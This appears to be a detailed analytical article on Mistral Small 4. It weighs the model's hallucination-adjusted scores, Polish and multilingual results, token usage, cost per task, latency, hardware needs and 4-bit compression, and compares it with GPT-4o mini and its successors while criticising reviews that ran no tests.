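Qwen3.5 122B: 24.4 − 65.8k

The two models are equal when k is about 0.2, meaning that a wrong answer does about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Small 4 is better when wrong answers do more harm than that, as they probably do in most professional work.

Any model with a negative score can raise it by declining questions at random, so Small 4's score does not prove that it is good at identifying the questions it would get wrong. If Qwen3.5 122B had skipped a random quarter of the questions, it would have scored about −31, nearly the same as Small 4.

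For someone reading an answer, a more direct measure is the share of a model's attempted answers that are right. Excluding partly correct answers, that share was 29 percent for Small 4 in reasoning mode, 27 percent for Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super, and 23 percent for gpt-oss-120b. On questions this hard, an answer from any of the four is more likely to be wrong than right.

Everyday questions are much easier than the test's, so Small 4 should get far fewer of them wrong. But the test includes an instruction that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, and users' prompts usually don't. Without that instruction, Small 4 may decline to answer less often. It is easy to add to a prompt.

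Some cheap models invent answers far less often. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26 percent. These figures give a score of about −6, well above Small 4's −30, although Haiku answered fewer questions correctly. They suggest that such models may suit systems with a search tool, because a model that recognises when it doesn't know an answer can look it up.

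The leading models were far ahead on both measures soon after Small 4's release. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 33, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Small 4's −30 therefore can't be compared with results on the new version, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on that version, 8 percent, so a model doesn't have to be large or knowledgeable to avoid inventing answers.

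Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, but there is little sign that this affected the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of the new version differed by 0.2 points on average.

### Polish language and culture

The Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency benchmark (PLCC) covers grammar, vocabulary, history, geography, art and entertainment, and culture and tradition. Codesota, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an average of 56.3 percent for Small 4. It cites the benchmark's own results page as its source but does not specify which mode the model ran in.

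The older model in the table is Mistral Small 3, from January 2025, which averaged 39.0 percent and ranked 140th, according to Codesota's *Mistral-Small-24B-2501*.

| Category | Small 3 | Small 4 | Gain in points | Small 4's rank of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and entertainment | 33 | 53 | 20 | 84 |
| Vocabulary | 36 | 52 | 16 | 89 |
| Grammar | 45 | 56 | 11 | 93 |
| Geography | 42 | 64 | 22 | 105 |
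| History | 49 | 64 | 15 | 110 |
| Culture and tradition | 29 | 49 | 20 | 112 |
| **Average** | **39.0** | **56.3** | **17.3** | **101** |

The average gives each category equal weight. All the category scores are whole percentages, which would fit 100 questions per category. If so, each category score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the average has one of about 2. The 17-point improvement over Small 3 would then be far too large to be chance, but the differences between categories are less certain.

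Small 4's highest scores don't show where it is strongest relative to other models. It got 64 percent in both history and geography but ranked below 100th in each, so those questions must be easier for most models. It ranked best in art and entertainment, where it scored 53 percent. Compared with other models, it did somewhat better in grammar and vocabulary than in history, geography and traditions.

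A low score on a test like this can reflect missing facts as well as poor Polish, since a model that writes perfect Polish could still fail a question about a local custom missing from its training data. The grammar and vocabulary scores are therefore better evidence of how well Small 4 knows Polish, and both are only a little above 50 percent.

### Other languages

There is little outside evidence on Small 4's other languages. OpenRouter's page for Qwen3.5 122B, *Qwen*, lists a score of 89 on Artificial Analysis's Multilingual Index with reasoning and 86 without, but OpenRouter's October results for Small 4 include no score on that index. Small 4 failed almost completely to transcribe East Asian pages in *socOCRbench*, but this was a failure to read images, and the model may handle typed Chinese or Japanese much better.

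*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 language models in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The results below describe those models as a group and are not scores for Small 4, but they give some idea of what to expect.

In the grammar task, a model reads sentences by professional linguists and judges whether each is correct. The sentences turn on rules that English lacks, such as vowel harmony in Finnish, where the vowels in a suffix have to match those in the word. Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

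MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, FN the number it misses, TN the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. Perfect judgement scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The best model scored only 0.36, about what a model would get by catching 30 of 50 faulty sentences and wrongly flagging 12 of 50 correct ones. The linguists had deliberately kept the hardest sentences, so models would do better on ordinary mistakes. The models' typical error was to accept a faulty sentence, which is a reason not to rely on a language model as the only proofreader.

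In the translation task, a model translates an English text into another language and back. Three judge models from different companies then compare the result with the original. The judges therefore don't need to know Fijian, for example, but a good final English version doesn't guarantee that the Fijian translation was good.

Translation quality closely followed the amount of training text available in each language. Its correlation with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was 0.86. English makes up 41 percent of that archive, French 4.6 percent, Polish 2.0 percent and Fijian 0.0001 percent. If Small 4 follows the same pattern, it will translate French better than Polish, and Fijian much worse than either. But Mistral may have trained it on a different mix of languages, so a company that needs a particular language should test the model on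 its own texts.

Burkert and colleagues also found that reasoning reliably improved translation. For spotting grammatical errors it helped less, and it made some models worse.

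## Is it cheaper and faster to use than its rivals?

Mistral Small 4 writes less than its three closest rivals, and in November 2026 it cost about 4 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. But it scores lower than those rivals, and in reasoning mode it takes about 14.5 seconds to begin its answer. Users who run it at full accuracy on their own hardware need about twice as much memory as they would for gpt-oss-120b.

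### How much each model writes

Customers pay for a model's reasoning as well as its answer, so a model that reasons at length can be expensive even at a low price per token. The launch statement that OKX reposted gives how much output each model used to complete the index in March 2026. The table adds list prices from later in the year, including $0.595 for gpt-oss-120b, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*.

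| Model | Output tokens | Score | Points per million tokens | Price per million | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 (non-reasoning) | 4 million | 19 | 4.8 | $0.60 | $2 |
| Small 4 (reasoning) | 52 million | 27 | 0.52 | $0.60 | $31 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 78 million | 33 | 0.42 | $0.595 | $46 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (reasoning) | 91 million | 42 | 0.46 | $3.20 | $291 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (reasoning) | 110 million | 36 | 0.33 | $0.90 | $99 |

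Small 4 used a third fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120b and less than half as many as Nemotron 3 Super. Qwen's output cost about nine times as much as Small 4's, mainly because Alibaba charges over five times as much per token. The token counts are only roughly comparable, since each company splits text into tokens differently.

Whether 52 million tokens is a lot depends on the comparison. In April, Dataconomy repeated an assessment that called it "somewhat higher than average", against a median of 15 million for open models of similar size. By November, Artificial Analysis called the model "very concise", with 23.9 million tokens against a median of 63.8 million. Artificial Analysis compares reasoning and non-reasoning models together, so the median rises as the share of reasoning models grows.

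### Does brevity cost accuracy?

Small 4 scores more points per token than all three rivals, but this measure favors any model that produces little output, because the first few points take fewer tokens than later ones. By the same measure, Small 4's non-reasoning mode is nine times as efficient as its reasoning mode, although it scores 8 points lower. A program that answered "B" to every question on a four-option test would be more efficient still, scoring about 25 percent with almost no output.

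Switching on Small 4's reasoning adds 48 million tokens and 8 points, or one point for every 6 million tokens. Moving from Small 4 to Qwen3.5 122B adds 39 million tokens and 15 points, or one point for every 2.6 million. Qwen's longer output is therefore more than padding, though each of those 15 points costs about $17 in output.

Another method is to compare the models' accuracy at the same number of tokens. Marie did this with the compressed versions and concluded that Small 4 trailed Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5 122B in efficiency too. Nemotron was the most efficient of the three in these tests, although it produced the most output on the Intelligence Index. The index includes long agent tasks, while Marie's examples are mathematics and science questions, so a model's efficiency on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

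The tokens Small 4 saves by giving short answers could be used for retries, but retries seem to help it less than they help its rivals. On coding tests such as LiveCodeBench, Marie found that Qwen and Nemotron improved meaningfully with retries, which made Small 4's good first-try results look less impressive.

The best evidence for Mistral's selling point comes from the autumn, when Small 4 scored 11 on the index using 54 million tokens and gpt-oss-120b scored 12 using 84 million, on slightly different releases of version 4.3. Small 4 therefore got nearly the same result with about a third less text. However, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort, and the model produces shorter output at lower settings.

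### Mistral's figures for answer length

In its launch post, Mistral AI reports that Small 4 outputs 1,600 characters on AA-LCR, while Qwen models output 5,800 to 6,100 for comparable performance. It also reports that Small 4 outputs 20 percent fewer characters than gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench. Both claims are for reasoning mode.

No outside tester has published answer lengths for Small 4 on either test, so the totals for the whole index are the nearest check. They make the 20 percent saving over gpt-oss-120b believable. Qwen3.5 122B wrote 1.75 times as much as Small 4 on the index, less than the 3.5 to 4 times that Mistral reports for AA-LCR, though the ratio could differ on a single test. The claim of "comparable performance" is harder to defend, because LLMBase's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's results, lists 66.7 percent for Qwen on AA-LCR, 22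 points above Small 4.

Mishra gives a far larger saving on LiveCodeBench, 2,100 characters against 23,600 for gpt-oss-120b, but this comes from mixing reasoning and non-reasoning modes. If gpt-oss-120b wrote 23,600 characters, 20 percent less would be about 18,900, nine times Mishra's figure for Small 4. On AA-LCR, Mishra lists 200 characters, an eighth of Mistral's 1,600, and labels the figure "instruct mode", meaning non-reasoning mode. The 2,100 characters almost certainly come from that mode too. Users who want the reasoning-mode scores have to accept the longer output.

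### Cost per task

Users pay for input as well as output. An agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model processes the same text many times. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, the company's cost-per-task figure includes new input, repeated input, reasoning and answers, and weights each test as the index does.

Small 4 cost 2 cents per task in the autumn, and gpt-oss-120b cost 11 cents. The two models have almost the same prices for new input and output, and Small 4's shorter output saves less than a cent per task. The price of repeated input accounts for most of the gap. Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price that assumes seven parts repeated input, two parts new input and one part output:

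blended price = 0.7 × repeated + 0.2 × new + 0.1 × output

Mistral Small 4 costs $0.15 per million tokens for new input and $0.60 for output, with a blended price of $0.10. Repeated input must therefore cost about $0.014 per million tokens, roughly a tenth of the price of new input. On gpt-oss-120b, repeated input costs $0.125 per million tokens.

Small 4's lower price for repeated input is enough to explain most of its cost advantage. gpt-oss-120b cost 11 cents per task. Output made up less than 2 cents of that, so input cost about 9 cents, which would buy about 750,000 tokens at the model's repeated-input price. The same input would cost about 1 cent at Small 4's price, and Small 4's own output would add about 1 cent more, for a total of about 2 cents. Someone who sends single questions with no repeated text would save much less.

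The discount appears to be recent. In the summer, Artificial Analysis listed a blended price of about $0.20 for Small 4, which matches the formula without a discount, and a cost of 10 cents per task. At that time Grok 4.3, a proprietary model from SpaceXAI, cost 15 cents per task and scored 38, compared with 20 for Small 4. By autumn, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 38, but it cost 18 cents per task, nine times as much as Small 4. On the harder tests of version 5.0, Small 4's cost rose to 4 cents per task.

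### Why Vals AI's cost is 35 times higher

Vals AI reports that Small 4 cost $1.39 and took 554 seconds per test on the Vals Index. The model's page does not explain how Vals AI calculates the cost, but the two figures allow a rough estimate of how much went to input and output. In spring, Small 4 produced about 142 tokens per second. If it worked through each test one step at a time, it could write at most 79,000 tokens in 554 seconds, which would cost about 5 cents. The other $1.34 must then have paid for input, nearly 9 million tokens at the normal price. An agent would reach that total in 100 steps if it sent an average of 90,000 tokens each time.

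Vals AI's tests therefore seem to involve much longer jobs than the average task on the Intelligence Index, which also includes thousands of short factual questions. Vals AI's result dates from May, apparently before the discount on repeated input began. If nearly all the input was repeated, the same job would now cost roughly 20 cents.

The times also differ in what they count. Artificial Analysis divides the number of output tokens by the model's speed, which leaves out the time tools take to run. Vals AI's 554 seconds may include that time. Neither company's cost is wrong, but a business should estimate its own cost from the number of steps and the amount of text in a typical job.

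### Speed and delay

In November, Small 4 took 1.7 minutes per index task, against a median of 4.6 minutes for open models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis. This is partly because it generates little text and Mistral's servers are fast. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists Small 4 at 172 tokens per second in reasoning mode. However, the time per task includes failed tasks, so an agent that gives up early looks fast.

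Someone waiting for a reply may still find Small 4 slow. In reasoning mode, it took 14.5 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, more than twice the median of 6.5 seconds. Its first reasoning token arrived after 0.8 seconds. At 172 tokens per second, the remaining 13.7 seconds correspond to about 2,400 tokens of reasoning.

The median is a demanding standard, because the group includes models that answer without reasoning. A comparison with the two rivals below is fairer. Artificial Analysis estimates the total wait for a 500-token answer, about a page of text, as

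total wait = time to first answer token + 500 / output speed

| Model | First answer token | Tokens per second | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 (non-reasoning) | 1.6 s | 162 | 4.7 s |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 11.0 s | 195 | 13.6 s |
| Small 4 (reasoning) | 14.5 s | 172 | 17.4 s |
| Qwen3.5 122B (reasoning) | 18.0 s | 144 | 21.5 s |

The figures for gpt-oss-120b are from the autumn, and Qwen's speed comes from an earlier measurement of its non-reasoning mode in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*. Small differences mean little, since another November measurement put Small 4's delay at 12.4 seconds. For a chat assistant, choosing between reasoning and non-reasoning mode matters more than choosing among these models.

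Nemotron 3 Super can be much faster than Small 4. When Nemotron launched in March, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured up to 484 tokens per second from companies that host it. Customers can look for a faster host of an open model, but in November Artificial Analysis still listed only Mistral as an API provider for Small 4.

No one outside Mistral has published a test of its claim that Small 4 handles three times as many requests per second as Small 3. The claim is plausible because Small 3 uses all 24 billion of its parameters for every token, 3.7 times as many as Small 4 uses.

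### Running the model on your own hardware

Mistral distributes Small 4 at 8-bit precision, or one byte for most parameters, so its 119 billion parameters take up about 119 gigabytes. That is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used in data centres. Mistral AI gives a minimum of four H100s, two of the newer H200s or one B200. Its wording, "4x NVIDIA HGX H100", probably means four processors, although HGX is Nvidia's name for a board that holds several. The launch command on the model card splits the model across only two processors, and vLLM also recommends two H200s or B200s.

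Two H100s could hold the parameters, with about 40 gigabytes to spare. A server also needs memory for the text it is processing, and longer requests and more simultaneous users require more of it. Small 4 compresses this text using multi-head latent attention. In one user's set-up, 911,000 tokens took about 20 gigabytes, so a single request of the full 256,000 tokens would need about 6 gigabytes. But vLLM warns that two H200s can run out of memory at the full length and suggests reducing the limit to about 131,000 or 65,000 tokens.

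By contrast, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single H100. It has almost as many parameters as Small 4, but OpenAI released it in a 4-bit format that takes up only 60.8 gigabytes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025). Because OpenAI released the model in this format, users lose none of the intended accuracy by running it at that size. The newer Qwen 3.8 27B would need only about 27 gigabytes even at 8 bits.

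### What 4-bit compression saves and loses

Mistral also offers a 4-bit version of Small 4. The compression rounds each number to one of 16 levels, the most that four bits can represent, and stores scaling factors to restore its approximate magnitude. Storing every parameter in 4 bits would take about 60 gigabytes, but the actual file is larger because Mistral left the image encoder and some other sensitive parts at higher precision. The sizes of the rivals' 4-bit versions, apart from gpt-oss-120b's, come from Marie.

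| Model | 4-bit size | Room left on an 80 GB H100 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.8 GB | 19 GB |
| Small 4 | 70.8 GB | 9 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 80.4 GB | none |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 82.9 GB | none |

Of the other three models, only Small 4 has parameters that fit on an H100, but this leaves just 9 gigabytes for users' requests and the software, which is very little. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4*, the technical description of the compressed version, describes launching it on two processors. According to vLLM, a single B200 is enough if the user reduces the maximum length of requests.

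The 4-bit version also runs on a desktop computer. William (2026), in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, describes a test on an Nvidia machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The model produced 23 tokens per second for one user, or 28 after changes to the settings. With 16 simultaneous requests, the total rose to 93 tokens per second, or about 6 per user. The original set-up crashed at 32 requests. At 28 tokens per second, 2,400 tokens of reasoning would take nearly a minute and a half, so reasoning mode would be tedious for conversation. William hoped for 50 to 60 tokens per second, the speed he associated with gpt-oss-120b.

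The effect of compression on accuracy is less clear. Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy and warns users of the 4-bit one to "expect lower performance on long context", but gives no figures. Nvidia reported that its 4-bit Nemotron 3 Super kept 99.8 percent of the original's accuracy on its median test. That result may not apply to Small 4, which Mistral compressed only after training. Anyone who wants the model for long reports, one of the uses Mistral promotes, should test the compressed version on those reports before buying hardware.

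## How does it compare with GPT-4o mini, and what did French reviewers find?

Mistral Small 4 is clearly better than GPT-4o mini at difficult science questions, even without reasoning. On three other Artificial Analysis tests, their scores were close enough for chance to explain the difference. OpenAI's newer small models are stronger than Small 4, but GPT-5.4 mini costs at least five times as much per token. In France, the software company Emelia published a comparison that puts Small 4 far ahead of GPT-4o mini, but the comparison doesn't describe any tests by Emelia itself.

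### Why GPT-4o mini is still a yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024 for high-volume work such as customer support. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024), the model cost over 60 percent less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini and Small 4 have the same list price, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

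Repeated input costs 1.4 cents per million tokens on Small 4 and roughly 7 cents on GPT-4o mini, judging by the blended price of $0.14 per million tokens in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o mini*.

Mistral also helped make GPT-4o mini a standard rival. In March 2025, Mistral AI announced in *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) that its new model outperformed GPT-4o mini. Mistral used other companies' reported scores where it could and ran its own tests otherwise. Willison (2025), in *Mistral Small 3.1*, noted that he had not seen any outside confirmation.

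The two models' published scores are closer than the announcement suggests. The table combines percentage scores from two DeepBenchmark pages, *Mistral Small 3.1 24B* and *GPT-4o mini*. The scores apparently come from the models' makers.

| Test | Subject | Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Science | 46.0 | 40.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 88.4 | 87.2 |
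| MATH | Mathematics | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 68.9 | 56.7 |

Small 3.1 was better with images and on GPQA, but the other three results are practically ties. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 1.2-point lead means two more problems solved. The French trade site ActuIA, citing Mistral's benchmarks, reported in *Mistral AI launches Mistral Small 3.1* that the model surpassed GPT-4o mini on MMLU, but in the figures above it was slightly behind.

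A year later, Mistral's launch post for Small 4 no longer mentioned GPT-4o mini in its text and compared Small 4 with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen instead. Artificial Analysis now labels GPT-4o mini "deprecated" and recommends GPT-5 mini, although two companies still offer the old model through an API. Beating GPT-4o mini is therefore a low bar in 2026, but the comparison still matters to businesses that built software on it and are considering switching.

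### Emelia's comparison

Emelia sells software for finding and emailing potential customers. On 17 March 2026, the day after Small 4's release, it published a guide, *Mistral Small 4*, with these scores:

| Test | Small 4 | GPT-4o mini | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 40.2% | 31.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 64.8% | 13.2 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten answer options per question instead of four. Emelia calls the scores "official and community results" but does not say who produced any of them. They appear to come from at least two testers.

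GPT-4o mini's 40.2 percent probably comes from OpenAI, because DeepBenchmark lists it beside MMLU, HumanEval and MMMU scores that match OpenAI's launch post exactly. OpenAI measured those three with its own testing program, simple-evals. DeepBenchmark labels the 40.2 percent "GPQA" without specifying the Diamond set that Emelia names, but this makes little practical difference, because Artificial Analysis measured a similar 42.6 percent on GPQA Diamond.

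The 64.8 percent matches Artificial Analysis's MMLU-Pro result for GPT-4o mini, which Design for Online republished in *OpenAI: GPT-4o-mini*. So Emelia's column for GPT-4o mini seems to combine one score from OpenAI with one from an outside tester.

The origin of Small 4's two scores is less certain. LLM Stats, which mostly collects scores from the models' makers, also lists 71.2 percent for the model on GPQA. VentureBeat described a launch chart that included Small 4's result on MMLU-Pro. Mistral is therefore the most likely source of both scores, but neither appears in the text of its launch post or model card.

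Artificial Analysis measured 76.9 percent with reasoning and 57.1 percent without. The 71.2 percent figure matches neither but is closer to the first, so it looks like a reasoning score that came out slightly lower, which can easily happen on a test of 198 questions. If so, Emelia compared a model that reasons before answering with one that cannot.

Such a comparison can still be useful to someone who wants the best answer and doesn't mind waiting. But reasoning multiplied Small 4's billed output on the Intelligence Index by 13, and Artificial Analysis found that its answer took 14.5 seconds to begin, compared with 3.0 seconds for GPT-4o mini. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost very different amounts per answer.

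The MMLU-Pro comparison is harder to check because the copies of Artificial Analysis's results on Dataconomy include no MMLU-Pro score for Small 4 in either mode. There is therefore no matching outside measurement to compare with GPT-4o mini's 64.8 percent. The 13-point gap is far too large to be chance on a test with about 12,000 questions, but differences in mode or procedure could account for part of it.

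### The fairest match: one tester, no reasoning

Artificial Analysis tested both models on four of the same benchmarks. GPT-4o mini has no reasoning mode, so the fairest comparison is with Small 4's non-reasoning mode. The table shows percentage scores, from Design for Online for GPT-4o mini and from Dataconomy for Small 4. The last column adds Small 4's scores with reasoning on.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Small 4, non-reasoning | Difference in points | Small 4, reasoning |
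|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.1 | +14.5 | 76.9 |
| SciCode | 22.9 | 28.1 | +5.2 | 38.0 |
| IFBench | 31.0 | 32.8 | +1.8 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 9.5 |

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much of each difference could be chance. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

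For GPQA Diamond, the standard error is about 5 points. Small 4's lead is nearly three times that, so it is probably real. Correcting for lucky guesses makes the lead look larger. By the formula in the section on reasoning, GPT-4o mini could solve about 23 percent of the questions without guessing, and Small 4 about 43 percent.

The other differences are all less than twice their standard errors. On SciCode, Small 4 solved about 15 more of the 288 subproblems, which suggests but does not establish an advantage in scientific programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o mini answered about six more of the 2,158 questions correctly. Its score may be slightly too low because the larger GPT-4o was among the models used to select the exam's questions.

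Much of Small 4's advantage in these results comes from reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning more than doubles its lead over GPT-4o mini, from 14.5 to 34.3 points. On IFBench, reasoning accounts for nearly all of the 17-point lead. A business that switches from GPT-4o mini to Small 4 but leaves reasoning off should therefore not expect it to be much better at following unusual instructions. The business might notice faster replies, since Small 4 without reasoning starts answering after 1.6 seconds, about half GPT-4o mini's time.

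Other published scores are harder to compare. Artificial Analysis measured 14.7 percent for GPT-4o mini on AIME 2025, or between four and five of the 30 problems. Mistral reports 83.8 percent for Small 4 on that test, almost certainly in reasoning mode. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o mini scored 23.4 percent and Mistral reports 64 percent for Small 4, but the two scores may come from different sets of problems. Design for Online lists an Intelligence Index total of 12.6 for GPT-4o mini, below the 18.6 of Small 4's non-reasoning mode, but the totals may come from different versions of the index.

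### Summarising German documents

Much of the work businesses give to cheap models is simpler than GPQA. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration, including summarising laws, court decisions and ministry reports. The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports.

GPT-4o mini tied for second at summarising with a score of 0.770, behind Mistral Large 3 at 0.780. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.767 and gpt-oss-120b 0.758. Small 4 was not among the 39 models, although Dalerci and colleagues drew up their list in April 2026, a month after its release.

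The summarising score is the average of four measures. Two of them, BERTScore and SemScore, convert the model's summary and a reference summary into lists of numbers and calculate how similar they are in meaning. Another is the share of the model's summaries that are actually in German. The remaining measure, factual correctness, works in steps:

1. A judge model breaks both summaries into separate claims.
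2. It checks what share of the model's claims the reference supports (precision, P).
3. It checks what share of the reference's claims the model's summary covers (recall, R).
4. A program combines the two shares as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For example, if the reference supports 6 of a summary's 8 claims and the summary covers 6 of the reference's 10, P is 0.75, R is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. A summary therefore loses points both for adding unsupported claims and for omitting claims in the reference.

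GPT-4o mini was the judge, so it graded its own summaries as well as the other models' and may have favoured its own. Factual correctness makes up a quarter of the total score, so a bias of 0.012 on that measure would be enough to create GPT-4o mini's 0.003 lead over Small 3.1. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b would require a bias of about 0.05. The order of GPT-4o mini and Small 3.1 is therefore unreliable, but both probably belong near the top.

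Small 3.1 was also inconsistent, ranking first on two of the four document collections but 27th on Swiss court decisions. The average score would therefore be of little use to an office that mainly summarises court decisions.

MÖVE shows that a model can have a large lead on science questions without doing better at routine office work, though it provides no direct evidence about Small 4. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.761 at summarising, below GPT-4o mini. A business that uses GPT-4o mini only to summarise German documents could find that switching to Small 4 makes little difference. Comparing the two models on a sample of its own documents would be a better guide than GPQA.

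### GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini

Artificial Analysis recommends GPT-5 mini as the successor to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI then released GPT-5.4 mini on 17 March 2026 (Box, *OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini model card*), one day after Small 4 came out. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* that the newer model is significantly better than GPT-5 mini at coding, reasoning, images and tool use, and more than twice as fast.

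Both models beat Small 4 in most of the available results. AI Stats' *GPT 5 Mini* lists 82 percent on GPQA Diamond and 17 percent on Humanity's Last Exam for GPT-5 mini at high effort. Small 4's reasoning mode scored 76.9 and 9.5 percent. GPT-5 mini's figures apparently come from OpenAI and Small 4's from Artificial Analysis, so the 5-point gap on GPQA could reflect chance or different procedures. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 mini scored nearly twice as high, is harder to explain that way. GPT-5 mini also ranked higher overall on the Nanonets leaderboard for document work.

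GPT-5.4 mini leads Mistral Small 4 by the widest margin in agent work, where it scored three times as high on Terminal-Bench Hard. It also transcribed old documents more accurately in *socOCRbench*, though it had trouble with tables.

However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists prices of $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, which are 5 and 7.5 times Small 4's prices. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer would cost 1.2 cents on GPT-5.4 mini and 0.2 cents on Small 4. For routine work that both models do well, Small 4 is the better value.

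In agent work, GPT-5.4 mini succeeds three times as often as Mistral Small 4 but costs more than five times as much per token. Mistral Small 4 would be cheaper per successful task only if both models used similar amounts of text, a program could recognise failures, and each retry had the same chance of success. In practice, a model that lacks the skill for a task tends to fail at it again. Employees also have to deal with the failures, and their time costs far more than the tokens.

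The cheaper GPT-5.4 nano is closer to Small 4 in price, at $0.20 per million input tokens. The two were about equally poor at transcribing old documents in *socOCRbench*.

### What the French coverage adds

Emelia's guide covers reasoning, code and images, but it gives no prompts, answers or settings from any trial. Its verdicts on code and long documents repeat Mistral's claims about LiveCodeBench and AA-LCR. For images, it says only that the model can read them. Emelia calls the promise that one model can replace three "concrete and verifiable" but doesn't describe any attempt to verify it.

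The guide also has a heading for a comparison with Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 appears only in a table of features. For Qwen3.5 122B, Emelia repeats Mistral's claim that Small 4 gets comparable scores on AA-LCR with much shorter answers. The table lists Qwen3.5 122B as having about 22 billion active parameters, more than twice the real number. Emelia also estimates that Small 4 would cost $0.20 to $0.60 per million input tokens, which turned out to be too high.

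ActuIA's article about Small 3.1 also relies on Mistral's benchmarks. In October, the French technology magazine LeMagIT covered a different model, Mistral Large 4, in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026). The article concluded that Large 4 can't compete with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that its greatest weakness is how much it costs to run. This doesn't show what Small 4 costs to run, because Large 4 uses more than seven times as many parameters per token.

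None of this shows how well Small 4 writes French. The French government's website compar:IA is designed for that kind of question. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed chatbots and choose the one they prefer. Their votes are good evidence of whether people like a model's French, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because visitors may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Reviews that tested nothing

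Articles in English have the same problem. *Mistral Small 4 Review 2026* rates the model 8.4 out of 10 but describes no test. It repeats Mistral's figures for speed, answer length and AA-LCR, and also gives a HumanEval score of 92 percent without saying who measured it.

The review lists three reasoning settings, low, medium and high, but Small 4 accepts only "none" and "high". Anyone who had tried "medium" would have received an error message. The review also gives the input price as $0.40 per million tokens with reasoning enabled, but Mistral charges $0.15 with or without it.

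Breaking Agent's *Mistral Small 4 Tops Reasoning Benchmarks for Agent Use* says Mistral Small 4 has 22 billion parameters and was released on 3 March. The model actually has 119 billion parameters and was released on 16 March. The article also claims that Small 4 beats closed models three to five times its size. It names none of these models and gives no scores, and companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so readers cannot check the claim.

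The 22 billion figure may come from an older model, also called Mistral Small, that Mistral released in September 2024. LLMBase also confuses the two models. Its page for Small 4 lists a release date of 17 September 2024 and scores of 38.1 percent on GPQA and 52.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, which would put Small 4 behind GPT-4o mini on both tests. The page credits these scores to Artificial Analysis, so even a score credited to a reputable tester may belong to the wrong model.

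A real test usually includes details that a writer could not have copied from the launch post, such as the exact prompt, the mode and the model's answer. Willison published the commands he used on launch day, including the model's full name and his request for a drawing written as code, so anyone can repeat his test. One drawing is little evidence of how Small 4 compares with GPT-4o mini, but it does come from running the model. Mishra's three tasks for Analytics Vidhya also include these details, except for the mode.
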